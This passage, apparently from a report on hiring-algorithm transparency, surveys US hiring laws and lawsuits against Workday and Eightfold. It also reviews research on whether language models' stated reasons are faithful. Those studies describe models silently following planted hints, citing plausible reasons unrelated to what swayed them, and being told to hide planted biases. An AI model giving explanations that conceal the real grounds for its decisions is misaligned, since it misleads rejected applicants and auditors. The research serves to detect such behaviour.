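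The duties under Local Law 144 seem not to have changed. In late August 2026, the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no amendments and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend Local Law 144. A proposed city law, the POWER Act, would let individuals sue over unlawful business practices. Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* discusses it mainly as a risk for companies that set prices by algorithm and calls its passage uncertain, so applicants like Imani can't count on being able to sue under it.

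### What other states require

New York City makes employers measure unequal results but does not forbid them. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's civil rights law has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, but it requires no audit. Illinois employers must also give notice that they use AI, though the state has not yet decided what the notice should contain. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the state had postponed its detailed rules as of June 2026.

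California comes closest to giving applicants an explanation. From 1 January 2027, regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency will require businesses to give notice before they use automated systems for significant decisions, including hiring. People can then ask about the system's logic and how the business used the output in their case. They can sometimes opt out, although there are exceptions for hiring. The regulations apply only if software replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by involving a person who understands the output, considers other information and has the authority to change the result. Uber's reviewers in Kraków would have had trouble meeting that standard, but applicants can't see whether a reviewer meets it.

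California's separate civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. These records could matter more to someone in Imani's position than a published ratio, because a lawyer could demand them in a discrimination case.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering lending as well as hiring, that would have required deployers to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed and then amended it. From 1 January 2027, the amended law will let customers refused by a bank see and correct their data. A similar right would help a job applicant whose CV the software had misread, but it wouldn't show her how the tool treated other people.

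Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notice. Employers will have to give the tool's trade name, its purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data came from. Cunningham and Witt note that earlier versions of the bill would also have given rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law doesn't require employers to audit their software for bias or to show anyone the results of their own tests. Employers will still have some reason to test, because courts may consider that testing when they hear a discrimination claim.

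## Language models that screen job applicants

Suppose the insurer Imani applied to replaces its scoring software with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model can write a paragraph about every applicant, so the insurer could send Imani reasons at almost no cost. The reasons would probably read better than anything Owen got from his bank, but they might not be true. Interpretability researchers and Imani both want to know what made the model reject her, so the two fields have more in common here than in any earlier case.

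### How a language model rejects someone

A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. To screen applicants, the employer's software gives it a job description, a CV and an instruction to answer yes or no. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software typically takes the more likely answer. An employer that wants a ranking can ask the model for a score out of 100, or sort applicants by the probability the model gives to "yes".

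Asked whether to interview Imani, a model might assign a probability of 49 percent to "yes" and 51 percent to "no". No written rule about experience or qualifications produced those figures. A small change to her application could shift them by two points and get her an interview, but the same shift would not change the result for an applicant at 80 percent.

The model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answer, one likely word after another. If the insurer asks for reasons after a "no", the model writes what usually follows a rejection, and almost every CV has some gap or missing skill to mention. The insurer can instead ask for the reasoning first, known as a chain of thought. That text can affect the answer because the model uses it to predict the final word. But an applicant's name can also affect which strengths and weaknesses the text emphasizes, even when the text doesn't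 mention the name.

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it matches what influenced the model's answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that had no influence. Suppose an applicant named Imani is denied an interview because of her name, but her rejection letter mentions only her lack of management experience. The letter is incomplete, and if management experience made no difference, it is also unsound.

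### Testing the reasons

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are incomplete without looking inside the model. They ask it a question, change one detail, and ask again. If the answer changes, they check whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test on models that reasoned step by step. In one version, the example questions they gave a model all had option A as the correct answer. The model then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for A that did not mention the pattern.

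Newer "reasoning models" are trained to work through problems at length before answering, which raised hopes that their reasoning would more faithfully reflect how they reach their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download.

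Young put 498 multiple-choice questions to each model, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it before. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 40 to 90 percent. The rate was 36 percent for the hint about a previous answer.

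These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 percent in Young's test, almost twice as high as in Anthropic's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. When the same 10,276 cases were judged by a second method, the overall rate rose from 70 to 83 percent.

Young also compared the models' reasoning, which companies often hide from users, with their final answers. This comparison used a cruder keyword search, but the differences were large.

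| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 73% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 88% | 29% |

An employer would most likely base Imani's letter on the final answer, which is the less informative of the two. But the tests used exam questions with planted hints, and a model may need less reasoning to assess a CV than to solve a difficult science problem.

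### One CV, two verdicts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models' reasons for hiring decisions. They varied the name and pronouns on 111 real CVs from people in information technology to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With a plain prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these last three models to reason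 first removed the gap, but it returned in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, which also had a gap.

Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points. The models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gaps by sex were generally smaller. The gaps remained when the researchers left out the parts of Meta's careers page that praise diversity, which might have explained them.

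The researchers used keywords and a second model to search the written reasoning for any mention of race or sex, and found none. They also looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and the reasoning for these didn't mention race or sex either.

In one example, a model screens the same CV under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The CV shows about 20 years of technical work in the military and an engineering degree. Both times, the model's reasoning lists the experience as a strength, and the CV's presentation and the lack of private-sector work as weaknesses. The model answers yes for Williams, with the explanation that the strengths outweigh the weaknesses, but no for Baker, with the explanation that the same weaknesses mean he might not be in the top tier.

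A manager could see the problem with Baker's rejection only by comparing it with the other version, much as the man outside Le Merrer and Trédan's nightclub needs to see someone else in white shoes walk in.

Applicants who receive the same decision can also receive different reasons for it. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally qualified candidates whom a model rejects. The candidate with a white man's name learns which experience is missing and that the employer might reconsider, while the candidate with a Black woman's name learns only that she doesn't appear to meet the requirements. Only the first candidate knows what to do next, but an audit that counts only acceptances and rejections would miss this difference.

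### Looking for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks tested race and sex because people already worried about them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for other factors. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might sway a decision. Their software then writes two versions of each application, one with more of the suggested factor and one with less, and gives both to the model being tested.

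The method reports a factor if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

A study tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, and they usually didn't cite gender or race. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a software job whose description listed no spoken-language requirement. In lending, two models favoured applications written in a formal tone. An audit that only swapped names would have missed the preferences for Spanish speakers and formal writing.

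To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalize certain factors and not to mention this in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 planted biases. But it can only find factors that the first model suggests, and rewriting an application sometimes changes more than the factor under test.

The method's second condition also makes it miss some misleading reasons, because it counts race as disclosed even when the reasoning mentions race only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' likely ethnicity, and in loan cases it added comments such as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If ethnicity affected one of those decisions, the stated reason would be false, but the method would not report it. A deployer therefore can't treat a factor's absence from the results as proof that the stated reasons were true.

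### Editing the model instead of its instructions

Telling the models not to discriminate had failed, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing their activations, the long lists of numbers a language model turns each word into as it processes text. The researchers ran invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes through four open models and recorded the activations. They used the average difference between two groups' activations to find a direction that corresponds roughly to race, and another for sex.

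They then edited the activations whenever the model read a CV. If v is the original list of numbers, u the direction for race (scaled to length one) and b the midpoint between the two groups, the edited list is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u measures how far along the race direction a CV lies. Suppose Black candidates average 6 on this scale and white candidates 2, so the midpoint is 4. If Imani's CV is at 5.5, the edit subtracts 1.5, and if another applicant's is at 2.5, it adds 1.5. Both end up at 4, and their activations don't change in any other direction. The researchers made this edit for every word at every layer of the model, and did the same for sex.

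The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the CVs had no names and the researchers instead added membership of an alumni group, either at a historically Black college such as Morehouse or at a mostly white university such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so an employer can't solve the problem just by removing names.

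The edit lowered the four models' scores on a standard test of knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. One of them, Gemma-3 12B, also went from accepting 53.5 percent of candidates to accepting 67 percent. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing even a 12-point gap by accepting more people from the less favoured half would raise the overall rate by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed other decisions too. The study doesn't establish whether the additional candidates were suitable.

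It also compares only Black with white candidates and men with women, leaving out age and disability. The edit requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a commercial model over the internet don't normally have. The model's maker could apply the edit for its customers, but outsiders could then confirm the improvement only by testing the results.

### What happens when auditors swap names

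Economists tested human employers this way long before language models existed, by sending out invented applications that were equivalent except for names common among Black or white Americans. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found, in a study published in 2022, that those with white-sounding names got more replies.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted that study to 14 language models. They built pairs of profiles that differed only in name, matched them to 6,006 real job advertisements, and had each model answer yes or no with no reasoning.

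| Who decides | Gap in interview or reply rates |
|---|---|
| Human employers, in the study by Kline and co-authors | 1.6 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023 (Gao and colleagues) | 2.1 points in favour of white names |
| 13 later models (Gao and colleagues) | From no clear gap to 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| Models given an employer's details (Karvonen and Marks) | Up to 12 points in favour of Black candidates |
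| Models that reason first (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Mostly 3 to 5 points in favour of Black names, where a gap appeared |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed after 2023, and suggest that later training to make models behave better overcorrected at first. The newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or sex. But they tested only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about a whole generation. They also gave the models bare profiles, and Karvonen and Marks found that models could pass simple tests but fail more realistic ones. None of the three audits covers the strongest models of late 2026.

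*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can affect its results about as much as demographic bias does. An employer that chooses its own test could therefore pick one that its model will pass. A better audit would test the exact prompt, job description and cut-off that the employer uses.

The average gap also understates how often names matter. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, or 5.8 percent. It chose only the white-named candidate in 953 of these pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, which produces the 2.1-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B's answers differed in 15 percent of pairs, though its gap was only 3 points. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model running on a company's servers can give different answers to the same question. But a model may reject many people because of their names and still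 have no average gap, if those rejections are split evenly between the two groups.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues use a standard test that ignores the pairs with matching answers. If b and c are the numbers of pairs won by each group, the test calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time if names made no difference on average. With 953 and 443, the result is about 186.

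### What an employer can do and Imani can't

A regulator or employer could test a screening model by swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs. The test can be done before the employer rejects anyone, and it doesn't require data on real applicants' race, which most of the audits published under New York City's law lacked. Because only the names differ, a consistent gap in results must come from them.

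Testing a model by changing the name on a CV misses other ways it can disadvantage a group. If a model penalizes career breaks, it will reject more women with children, but the name test won't reveal this. The audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 compare the selection rates of real applicants, so they could reveal it if the data were complete. An employer needs both tests, but the law requires only the audits.

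Imani could hardly run the name test herself. If the insurer's model were as biased as GPT-3.5-turbo, she would need about 600 pairs of applications for an even chance of a result above 3.84, and she can't send 1,200 applications to one insurer. She also can't edit the model, because it runs on someone else's computer.

The insurer could, in a few seconds, run her CV through the model under 50 typically white names and 50 typically Black ones. If the first set got 40 interviews and the second set 15, she would have the kind of counterfactual that Huang and Grote's Kenji needs, and good grounds for a human review. Local Law 144 doesn't require the insurer to run this check or tell her the result. Unless some other rule does, she is left with a written explanation that may have nothing to do with why she was rejected.

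A deployer that gives applicants the model's own explanation could break the law where true reasons are required. American lenders must name the factors they actually scored, and the EU's highest court held in CK's case that an explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied". A bank that pasted a model's explanation into Owen's letter would not know whether it had complied.

### The suit against Workday

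Rejected applicants have gone to court to find out more. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, which supplies many large employers. His CV lists a degree from Morehouse, one of the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test. He got none of the jobs, and one rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The case covers automated screening in general, and most of the rejections came before employers could have used today's language models.

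Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions and that discrimination law does not apply to a software supplier. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of the case proceed (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the selection of applicants to it. This matters for transparency because suppliers often hold the records but have no duties under Local Law 144.

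In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She later ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features. Without the list, applicants could not tell which of their rejections might have involved the software.

The most recent major ruling came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge let the claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs its tools from California. She granted other parts of Workday's request to dismiss. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is set for March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate...* (2026).

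These rulings determine what the plaintiffs may argue, not whether the software discriminates. To prove discrimination, the plaintiffs will need records of whom the software recommended and rejected, broken down by race, age and disability. The same kind of evidence revealed bias in the hospital score. By the March hearing, more than four years will have passed since Mobley sued.

### The suit against Eightfold

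In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software. Their claim, which doesn't depend on proving bias, is that Eightfold's assessments of applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that entitles Owen to see his credit file. An employer that uses such a report must normally give the applicant a copy before rejecting them, so that they can dispute any mistakes.

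Eightfold's software predicts how well applicants fit a job and can label them a "team player" or an "introvert" before a person reads their application, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the company also collects information about applicants from social media and elsewhere online. They want to know what the company holds on them and be able to correct it. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler said, as quoted by The National Law Review.

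Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses only data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. In April 2026, after the case had moved to federal court, it asked the court to dismiss it. Eightfold argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Applicants can't easily judge who is right about the data, because they haven't seen their files.

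The plaintiffs' argument lost some official support in May 2025, when the CFPB withdrew a 2024 circular that favoured applying the Act when employers use information gathered by other companies, as FindLaw notes. The plaintiffs are asking the court to stop Eightfold from using its tools until they comply with the Act, and to award damages. The Act allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large for a company that, according to The National Law Review, has a billion profiles.

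If the applicants win, they could correct errors such as a wrong job title or a social media post by someone with the same name. They would find it harder to dispute a label like "introvert", which is a prediction, not a recorded fact. A copy of the report would not show whether the same CV would have scored higher under another name.
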